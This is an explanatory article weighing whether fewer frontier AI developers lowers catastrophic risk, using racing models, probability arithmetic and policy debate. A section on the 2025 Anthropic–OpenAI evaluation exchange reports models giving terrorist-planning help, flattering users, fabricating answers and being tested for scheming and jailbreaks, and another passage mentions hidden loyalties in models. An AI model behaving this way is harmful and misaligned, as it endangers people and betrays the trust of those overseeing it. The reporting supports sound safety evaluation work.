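# Whether having fewer frontier AI developers makes AI safer

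## What "fewer developers" and "safer" mean

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. Only a handful of organisations do this in late 2026. People who fear catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm, disagree about whether having so few developers lowers that risk or raises it. Those who favour few developers expect less racing, meaning developing faster, or with less safety work, than a firm would choose if it had no rivals. They also expect that a few firms can agree to slow down more easily, and that a government can watch them more closely. Their opponents expect a few firms to steer regulation towards their own interests, hide more from outsiders and hold power that nobody else can check. They add that if everyone depends on the same few models, a fault in one does damage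 everywhere.

### A short history of the dispute

An early argument for having few developers relied on the hope that safety-conscious people would lead them. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* quotes the writer Scott Alexander's 2022 guess that DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had wanted to gather the field's talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could then take their time checking their work. Alexander labelled this as speculation. OpenAI expressed a similar idea in its 2018 Charter, where it promised to step aside for a safer project that was about to succeed.

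Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several, because training a model costs a great deal and running it costs little. A dominant producer may take more account of accidents and misuse, they wrote, since competition pushes firms to release quickly and spend less on safety research. But if the whole economy uses one model, it shares that model's weaknesses, and the model's owner has more influence over regulators. *Beyond Monoliths*, a 2025 paper on alternatives to dominant general-purpose models, blames the few dominant companies for concentrating power and the intense competition between them for rushed releases. Adding competitors would make power less concentrated but might well lead to more rushed releases.

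By 2026 hardly any head of a leading company was asking in public for fewer companies. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had told an interviewer he was uneasy about how quickly and accidentally power had become concentrated in the industry. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he would much rather see power spread among people than held by a "small handful of companies". These executives asked instead for a slower pace for everyone. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September and a second part on 30 November. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) lists the measures he suggested Congress consider: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators placed inside the companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may be used to help develop the next one.

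Critics answered that such rules would produce the concentration that the executives say they dislike. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, publicly called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (steering rules to benefit the firms they regulate) because big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported that others shared this fear. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objected on democratic grounds that a company that controls access to the frontier can come to see itself as the technology's governor, and that its good intentions are not a system of government. The Civitas Institute, a think tank, made a commercial case for having many competitors, citing the three carmakers that once dominated American sales as a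 warning.

Some positions do not fit on either side. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race among a handful of companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but argues that the remedy should not be left to those companies. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would apply regardless of the number of developers.

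### Who is at the frontier

As of early December 2026, the frontier developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. In September, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with its top competitors for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) identifies those competitors as Anthropic and Google.

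The list has no clear cutoff. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), four consumers who sued that month over an alleged agreement to slow AI named a fourth company, SpaceXAI. This is Elon Musk's AI developer, formerly xAI and now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Observers disagree about whether it still keeps up with the leading developers. Axios also put Microsoft among the top laboratories. A looser reading of "near the highest capability" would probably include Meta and the strongest Chinese developers. So a claim about "the number of developers" can refer to three firms or ten, depending on how many months behind the leader a firm can be and still count.

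Secrecy also makes it harder to tell which developers are at the frontier. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays reports that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are far more capable than anything the public can use. A company that withholds its best model for safety reasons will look to outsiders as if it has fallen behind. The definition above is therefore based on the models an organisation has trained, whether or not it has released them, although outsiders can often only guess what those are.

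### What the count leaves out

Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations control frontier development. It can be measured by the number of developers or by their market shares, and the shares can change while the number stays the same. Vipra and Korinek describe OpenAI as the clear market leader in mid-2023. By March 2026, Anthropic was taking 73 percent of spending by businesses buying AI tools for the first time and OpenAI about 27 percent, according to an Axios analysis cited in Jordamøn's *No More Side Quests* (2026). Neither firm had left the frontier. Economists often convert market shares into an "effective number" of firms by summing the squares of the shares and taking the inverse. Two equal firms score 2, while a split of 73 to 27 scores 1 / (0.73² + 0.27²), or about 1.65. That figure covers only new business customers in one month and omits Google, so it is a poor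 guide to who could build a dangerous system.

The leader's margin over its rivals, or lead, matters more for safety than share of sales, and arguments about the number of firms often rely on it implicitly. AI Impacts reasons that one safety-conscious company with a clear lead could move cautiously, whereas several leading companies might race. That comparison changes both the number of firms and the gap between them. Two firms of similar strength can race hard. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between those two companies.

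A count of developers also does not show who owns the chips and data centres they use. Microsoft holds a 27 percent stake in OpenAI, though The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Ties Up Loose Ends as Wall Street Awaits IPO* reports that the two firms agreed in April 2026 to let OpenAI sell through any cloud provider. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had invested in Anthropic by 2023. Overlapping backers make developers less independent of one another.

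AI Impacts bases an argument on this distinction, favouring horizontal integration, where rivals that do the same thing merge, and opposing vertical integration, where one company owns successive stages of production. Suppose one company makes the chips, another maintains the operating systems, a third collects the training data, a fourth trains the base models and a fifth adapts them for use. None has a direct competitor, so none needs to race, but any of the five could become worried and make progress harder for the rest. If one company owned all five stages, any slowdown would depend on that company's caution. AI Impacts notes that competition law usually takes the opposite view and is more suspicious of mergers between rivals. It also concedes that probably none of the five could stop development outright, because there are several ways to make progress.

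Rules that bind every developer are also distinct from the number of developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) borrows a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies working at full speed create a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. When outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40 percent, with the same three companies. The percentages are illustrative judgements, not forecasts, but anyone who attributes an improvement in safety to having fewer firms has to rule out that the rules caused it.

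### How the number can fall

Developers can merge, as Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, did in 2023. A merger keeps the staff and computing power but puts them under one management. It may ease the race between the two teams, although Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that teams inside a single project can also race.

A developer can also run out of money and quit. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railroad age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. The survivors would probably have less to spend for a while, so development might slow for reasons that have little to do with the number of competitors.

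Rules can keep firms out, by design or because compliance costs too much. The remaining firms then work under the same rules that excluded the others, so any gain in safety may come from the rules alone. Governments can also act abruptly. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. That order covered access to finished models, but a similar power over training could take a developer off the frontier.

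Finally, a government can merge the private developers into a single project that does all the frontier development in a country or alliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version led by the United States and its allies. Chipmakers would sell the most advanced chips to the project first, or at some point only to it, and private companies would either join or build smaller models on top of the project's own. The paper acknowledges that this concentrates power, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". This route also ties the developer to the state, which the others need not do, and the debate over such projects is largely about that tie.

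### Fixed total or fixed per firm

Every comparison between many developers and few involves an assumption, seldom stated, about what happens to the chips, money and researchers of the firms that disappear. In a fixed-total comparison, fewer firms divide the same total resources. In a fixed-per-firm comparison, each remaining firm keeps what it had, and the resources of the other firms disappear with them.

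Suppose *n* developers have resources *r* each, and all but *m* of them leave the industry. Let λ be the fraction of the departed firms' resources that passes to the survivors. The industry then has *r* × (*m* + λ(*n* − *m*)). If three firms become one, the survivor has 3*r* when λ is 1, which is the fixed-total case, and *r* when λ is 0, which is the fixed-per-firm case. λ is close to 1 in a merger and somewhere between 0 and 1 in a bankruptcy, since rivals will hire some of the staff and buy some of the chips.

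The choice of λ can reverse a conclusion. Forethought, a research group, considers the argument that a merged Western project would pool its computing power, pull further ahead of China and so be able to slow down later. That argument holds only if λ is near 1. Someone who expects fewer firms to mean fewer dangerous training runs is assuming a λ near 0. Both may be right, but only about different events. Forethought adds that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, so the gain is uncertain even with full pooling.

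Pooling also affects when systems should be compared. If a merged developer reaches a dangerous level of capability two years sooner, comparing it with separate developers on the same date means comparing a stronger system with weaker ones. Comparing them at equal capability is fairer for most risks, and it shows the two lost years as a disadvantage of the merger.

### The promise in OpenAI's Charter

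In 2018 OpenAI, which expected to compete in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), made an early case for consolidation. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans, and it worried that the late stages of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

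In the terms above, this is an exit with λ close to 1, because there is one fewer competitor and the leader gets its resources. The clause leaves open who decides whether the other project is safety-conscious and who estimates its chance of success. The same Charter commits OpenAI to avoiding uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", so it already contained both sides of the present dispute.

In June 2026, OpenAI's website still had the Charter, including the promise to step aside. But Altman left the promise out of the five operating principles he published on 26 April 2026, and in June OpenAI (2026) said those principles guide its work. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that the company will no longer step aside. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since Altman did not revoke the promise and expects periods of collaboration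 with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the promise, because OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company in October 2025, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* explains, and now has shareholders who would bear the cost of helping a rival.

### Safer against what

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control among the malfunctions. It has no separate heading for seizure of power. Forethought's division suits this question better: takeover by AI systems, the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who would misuse them, and coups by people who control AI.

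Having fewer developers may affect each of these risks differently. Loss of control becomes less likely if firms spend longer on safety because they are no longer racing, but more likely if a merger in the West prompts China to speed up. The risk of misuse depends largely on whether someone steals the model weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run a copy of a model. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on them. But it would also be more valuable to steal from, and if it grew large enough, spies would have more staff and buildings to target.

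Forethought is much less torn about seizure of power. Rival developers have the skill and motive to expose a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition in a model to serve one person or faction), and a commercial reason to sell their best systems to everyone else. Both protections weaken without rivals. For this reason, Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would be bad on balance, though it stresses its uncertainty. A reader who thinks loss of control is far more likely than a coup could accept nearly all of this argument and still favour a single project.

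### Three imagined worlds

Three imagined worlds make the arguments easier to test. The same rules bind the developers in all of them, unless an argument says otherwise.

- **One developer.** A single organisation does all the frontier work on Earth. A merged Western project with a Chinese competitor does not qualify, because that is a world of two.
- **Three level developers.** Three organisations have equal capability, and none has any lead. This is the closest of the three to the situation in December 2026.
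- **One leader and ten followers.** The leader is a year ahead, and the ten behind it are level with one another.

The world with eleven developers is the least concentrated by count, but its leading developer may be about as free to slow down as a lone developer, as long as its one-year lead lasts and nobody steals its weights. If the industry's total resources are held fixed, three evenly matched developers have a third each and a lone developer has all of them. If resources per firm are held fixed instead, the lone developer has no more than any one of the three.

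## More developers as more chances of disaster and more attempts at safety

The simplest argument for having few developers is that each one adds another chance of disaster. Suppose every frontier developer has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe over some period, their failures are independent, and one catastrophe is enough to ruin everyone. The chance that all *n* developers avoid catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 percent, the risk is 5 percent with one developer, 14 percent with three and 26 percent with six.

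The same arithmetic supports having many developers, because each is looking for ways to make AI safe. If each finds a working safety method with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* developers succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 20 percent, that chance is 49 percent with three developers and 74 percent with six.

These values of *p* and *q* are only illustrations. How the two formulas compare depends on what happens to a method after someone finds it. Suppose a working method removes all danger from any developer that uses it. If developers that find a method keep it private, each developer's risk falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *q*), here 4 percent, and the total risk is 1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ. If everyone adopts it in time, a catastrophe can happen only when no developer finds a method, so the total risk is (1 − *q*)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ].

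| Developers | Risk with no safety method | Chance that someone finds a method | Risk if the finder keeps it | Risk if all adopt it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% | 12% | 7% |
| 6 | 26% | 74% | 22% | 7% |

With six developers, sharing cuts the risk by about two thirds. But three developers who share everything are still more dangerous than one developer alone. Three would be safer only if *q* were above about 41 percent with *p* at 5 percent, or if *p* were above about 60 percent with *q* at 20 percent. So people who think any given developer will probably cause a catastrophe have more reason to want several attempts at safety, since extra developers add little to a danger that is already so high, though these people would presumably prefer to have no developers at all.

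### Weakest links and best shots

Economists call the two halves of this comparison weakest-link and best-shot problems. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) studied both for goods that a whole community shares. In a weakest-link problem, the worst performer determines the outcome for everyone, as when an island ringed by dikes floods because the lowest one gives way. In a best-shot problem, the best performer determines the outcome, as when many people search for a cure and one success is enough.

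Avoiding catastrophe is a weakest-link problem because it depends on the least careful developer. Finding a safety method is a best-shot problem because only one developer has to succeed. Using the method is a weakest-link problem again, since one developer that ignores it can still cause a catastrophe. For a discovery to protect everyone, the developer that makes it has to tell its rivals, and the method has to work on models they built differently. It also has to add little enough expense and work that they will accept it, and it has to reach them before they train a dangerous system. If any of these conditions fails, extra developers add risk faster than they remove it.

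The two kinds of problem also create different incentives. Hirshleifer showed that people contribute too little in best-shot problems because each can leave the work to someone else. The shortfall is much smaller in weakest-link problems, where nobody can make up for another person's lack of effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments where players contributed in turn. If AI developers behave the same way, *q* probably falls as *n* rises, since a firm that expects a rival to solve the safety problem has less reason to pay for its own attempt. But a firm that can sell a safer product, or wants to look responsible, benefits from the work even if a rival succeeds first.

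### Which developers, and how much computing power

The catastrophe formula gives every developer the same *p*, which is unrealistic. If three firms have risks of 2, 2 and 11 percent, an average of 5, their combined risk is about 15 percent. Closing one of the careful firms lowers it only to 13 percent, while closing the careless firm lowers it to 4 percent.

There is some evidence that developers differ this much in their practices. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI scored 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. The grades describe safety practices, not the probability of catastrophe, and a firm with poor practices may do little harm if its models are weak. Still, the three highest grades went to the three firms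 at the frontier. If one of them closed, there would be fewer developers, but the average grade of those left would be lower.

The formula also leaves out size. Suppose the danger comes from individual training runs, each with its own chance of ending badly. If three firms merge and the new firm carries out all their runs, the risk is still 14 percent. The merger reduces the risk only if the new firm does fewer runs or takes more care over each one. It might instead put all its computing power into one larger model, which could be more dangerous than anything the three would have built separately. The risk falls from 14 percent to 5 only in the fixed-per-firm case, where the computing power of the two missing firms disappears with them.

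How much each extra developer adds to the risk depends on how high *p* is. At 5 percent, the first developer adds 5 percentage points, the second 4.8 and the third 4.5, so they matter about equally. At 80 percent, the first adds 80 points, the second 16 and the third about 3, so stopping the last developer lowers the risk far more than going from three developers to one.

The number of developers may matter even less if the first to reach some decisive level of capability can prevent others from catching up. The risk is then the winner's *p*, however many rivals it had, unless the rivalry itself raised *p*. The formula also overstates the total risk if developers tend to fail together, for instance because they use similar technology.

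### The unilateralist's curse

Some catastrophes might come from a deliberate decision that turns out to be a mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such mistakes become more likely as more people gain the power to act alone, even if all of them want what is best for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

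Suppose three developers could each irreversibly publish the weights of a similar model. Publishing would do harm, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each developer estimates that value with an independent random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would wrongly publish about 16 percent of the time. With three developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84³, or about 40 percent, and with six it is about 65 percent. The risk rises even though no developer is greedy or biased in favour of publishing, because it takes only the most optimistic one to publish.

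The effect helps when the action is good. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to warn the public about a dangerous flaw, and the warning has a true value of +1. A lone developer wrongly stays silent 16 percent of the time, but three independent developers all stay silent only 0.4 percent of the time. More developers therefore make both reckless publications and useful warnings more likely.

Merging the developers would remove the curse, but so would any rule that gives the decision to one party. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas tested a deliberately silly rule, that the tallest person decides, in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013). In their model, the rule did nearly as well as a much more complicated statistical method, but it did not protect against the tallest person's own errors. A lone AI developer's errors would also go unchecked, and it would still publish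 wrongly 16 percent of the time.

Developers can also reduce the curse without merging. They can share their evidence before acting, defer to a law or institution that decides for everyone, or each require a higher estimated value before acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four, if the true values of possible actions and the errors in estimating them both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The curse is therefore a reason to take irreversible decisions jointly. A merger achieves this but loses the other developers' opinions.

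History offers mixed support. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, did, with disastrous results for farmland. The case of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, is harder to judge. In the 1970s its staff figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published the explanation because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public from scrutinising policy. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, points out that they concede the historical record does not clearly support their principle.

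### The case for parallel research

The formula for finding a safety method also requires the developers' attempts to be independent. If six developers all try the same method and it does not work, they all fail. More developers therefore help mainly if they try different methods.

The economist Richard Nelson studied aircraft development for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that trying several approaches in parallel makes most sense when the advance sought is large, when nobody knows which approach is best and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

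In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) retells Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40 percent chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs another $100 million and 50 months.

With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64 percent, the expected time falls to 50.8 months, and the expected cost falls to $88 million even though the air force pays for an extra prototype. A third prototype saves more time but raises the expected cost to about $91 million. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are the best choice.

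Scherer objects that Nelson ignored the option of trying designs one after another. If the air force builds a second prototype only when the first disappoints, and a third only when the second does, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. By the same reasoning, parallel research on AI safety is most valuable when time is short. A developer that has time to wait can try one method, learn from its failure and try the next.

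But a single organisation can also research several approaches in parallel. Scherer recounts that the US government's atomic bomb project began with five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the project cancelled the centrifuge production plant less than a year later. A planner who had backed only the favourite at the time could easily have chosen badly.

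A single AI developer could fund rival safety teams in the same way, and would have more money for them than three smaller firms. But its managers might not keep paying for approaches they did not believe in. Separate firms do not depend on the same managers' approval, although they may still all choose the fashionable approach.

### How much the developers' methods differ

In practice, the leading developers' safety work looks fairly similar. Since 2023, several of them have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their most advanced models and respond to danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many of these frameworks rely on working out how a model could cause harm, attacking it to find weaknesses and testing it for dangerous abilities. Developers differ in where they set their danger thresholds, how often they test, how much margin they leave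 between a test result and a threshold, and how they promise to respond. Some commitments go as far as deleting a model's weights, while others stop at pausing development.

Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index credited individual firms with distinct efforts, such as Anthropic's classifiers for blocking harmful requests and answers, and Google DeepMind's commitments to monitor its systems. But they also identified dominant approaches across the industry, including interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) and reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They objected that both can only detect a problem, and that "detection is not prevention". No firm scored above D+ for its work on existential safety.

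That similarity lowers the value of each extra developer. If nine developers made nine independent attempts with *q* at 20 percent, the chance of at least one success would be 87 percent. If their work amounted to only two independent attempts, the chance would be 36 percent. Nobody has measured the number of independent attempts, but the overlap in methods suggests that it is well below the number of developers.

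Konwinski wants variety to come from outside the leading companies. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic support, where scientists from many institutions could work openly on frontier-scale models. He compares safety to medicine and aviation, which improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he expects a poorer organisation to try alignment techniques that rich laboratories overlook. He has no results yet to support this. If he is right, society could have more attempts at safety without more companies racing to sell products, but anyone who trains frontier models also adds some chance of an accident.

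### Whether developers learn from one another

Developers publish some safety research. Forethought suggests that competition encourages this, since a firm can use its publications to look more responsible than its rivals. But Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that companies do much of their work on testing models for misalignment (a tendency to act against what people intend) internally, and publish it after long delays or not at all. They warned that this leaves blind spots. Anthropic has since released some of its test materials for other developers to use.

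Publishing a safety practice also doesn't guarantee that other developers will adopt it. Safety frameworks have been public, and free to copy, since 2023. Yet by the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute could find no published framework from the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. If a document takes longer than three years to spread, a costly technical method might take longer still. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes faster routes, including having companies report accidents and near misses to each other, share safety techniques and pool computing power for safety tests. These measures would also help smaller laboratories.

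In one such exchange, in June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its models' external filters so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Both published their results in August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and compared them with two of its own, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. For much of the testing, a version of Claude acted as an automated agent and held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company egregiously misaligned, but they saw worrying behaviour in all of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with harmful requests, sometimes giving detailed advice on planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, matched or outperformed Anthropic's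 models on most tests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI (2025) found a different set of weaknesses. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions meant to elicit made-up answers, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but also made more things up. In tests for scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

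These results suggest that models from two developers can have different faults even when the developers work in similar ways, and that outside testers with their own tests find useful information. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models. OpenAI said most of the problems Anthropic found matched its existing research priorities, but it valued the tests in areas it had explored less, such as whether a model would report its users' wrongdoing to outsiders.

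Both companies warned against reading the results as a ranking. Each knew its own models better, and a Claude model scored the conversations in Anthropic's tests. Some of OpenAI's tests reused prompts that people had written to defeat OpenAI's models, which may have made those tests easier for Claude. The exercise also covered only released models, so neither company could use it to find problems in a system still in development.

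An exchange like this needs at least two capable developers, so a lone developer couldn't take part in one. It could still invite government institutes or other independent evaluators to run tests. The exercise doesn't show that six developers would check one another better than two would.

### Stolen weights

Guarding model weights is another weakest-link problem. If three developers have equally capable models, a thief needs to break into only the worst-guarded one. If each has a 10 percent chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 27 percent. Merging the three would reduce the risk if the merged developer's chance of theft were below 27 percent.

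It might not stay below that, because the project would be better defended but also a more valuable target, and Forethought cannot tell which would matter more. Attacks might also start earlier, before the project had its defences ready. A single Western project would probably have access to the US government's best security, but the government could also provide that security to several private developers, or require them to reach the same standard. Cheaper security technology would also help separate firms.

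Forethought expects a merger to do more to prevent model theft by weaker thieves, who could no longer get in, than by China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have more reason to launch one. So a merger might limit how widely dangerous models spread without protecting the West's lead over China.

The number of valuable targets also depends on how far ahead the leader is. In the imagined world of one leader and ten followers, a thief who wants the best model has only one target, just as in the world with a single developer, but a thief who would settle for a model a year behind can attack the worst guarded of the ten followers. Either way, a successful theft gives a powerful model to someone who may ignore the original developer's safety rules and who is not included in counts of frontier developers.

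## How the number of rivals changes the pressure to cut safety

The catastrophe formula gives each developer a fixed risk *p*, however many rivals it has. People who worry about racing think *p* rises as rivals join, because a firm that stops to work on safety may lose to one that doesn't. They are right only if safety work slows a developer down, finishing first is worth a lot, and an extra rival makes a developer more willing to give up safety for speed. Only the last condition is about the number of rivals, and it isn't obvious. A firm with many rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so it might care less about a small gain in speed.

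### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

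A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping them.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε:

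- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, because the AI works with probability *s* either way and the team values its own success *e* more than a rival's. The cut therefore gains it ε*se*/μ.
- If it wins, a disaster is more likely by ε. It wins with probability 1/*n*, so the cut costs it ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until a further cut would lose them as much as it gains, which happens at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. If μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five.

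An extra rival makes a team less likely to win, and a team's own precautions matter only if it wins. A small cut in safety still improves its odds of winning by the same amount, so each team has less reason to be careful as the number of teams grows.

Hostility matters as much here as the number of teams. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk falls from 50 percent to zero with two teams, and from 80 percent to 60 percent with five.

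### When more teams make the race safer

The effect of adding rivals can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win and has little reason to cut safety, while a weak team has to take more risk to compete. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, a team takes full precautions if its capability is at least *en* − *e* + 1. Below that cutoff, its safety is its capability divided by the cutoff. The most capable team always wins, so a disaster can happen only if every team is below the cutoff.

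When *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, the cutoff is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five, so each team is more tempted to cut corners when there are five. But the chance that every team falls below the cutoff drops from (1.5/6)², or about 6 percent, to (3/6)⁵, or about 3 percent. When every team does fall below it, the best of five is usually proportionally closer to the cutoff than the best of two, so it takes more care and causes a disaster one time in six instead of one in three. The total risk is about 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

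Adding teams can lower the risk only if capability matters much more than cutting corners. At μ = 1, with the same enmity, the formula gives a risk of 56 percent for two teams and 72 percent for five. The two races are equally risky, at about 5 percent, when μ is about 3.8, so in this comparison the extra teams help only if the race is already fairly safe. If every team knows every other team's capability, adding teams always raises the risk.

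In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers were close to knowing nothing, since nobody could say how hard AI would be to build. Developers today know their own models well and can test their rivals' public ones. It is harder to say whether μ is high or low. If the leading developers are only weeks apart, skipping a few weeks of testing could decide who is first, which would make μ low. Armstrong and colleagues advised encouraging groups to merge and thought splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations.

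In the model, a lone team has nobody to beat, so it takes full precautions and its AI is perfectly safe. Real developers might cause a catastrophe even without pressure from rivals, because they do not know how to make a very capable system safe. The model therefore describes how rivals affect the care a team takes, and its percentages leave out the danger that exists without rivals. It also assumes that when a team disappears, the others become no more capable, which is the fixed-per-firm case.

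### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes instead that the whole industry has a fixed pool of resources, and that each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share the same pool, they put more of it into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, with a higher chance of ending in doom.

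They also found that a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Neither the paper's abstract nor the account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, gives the critical number, so it is unclear whether three developers would be above or below it.

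It can be rational for a firm to race to build AGI even when building it has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained that this is because a catastrophe would hurt the firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose a firm gets 10 if it builds AGI safely, nothing if a rival does, and −30 if there is a catastrophe, no matter who causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, building AGI is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −6, to the firm, so it would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −12, so the firm races.

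Bueno de Mesquita suggested that this could explain why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that binds everyone would free their firms from a race they don't want to be in. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a method from finance for timing irreversible investments, and similarly concludes that firms under enough competitive pressure deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss. The paper argues that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe deployment, an approach that would not require fewer firms.

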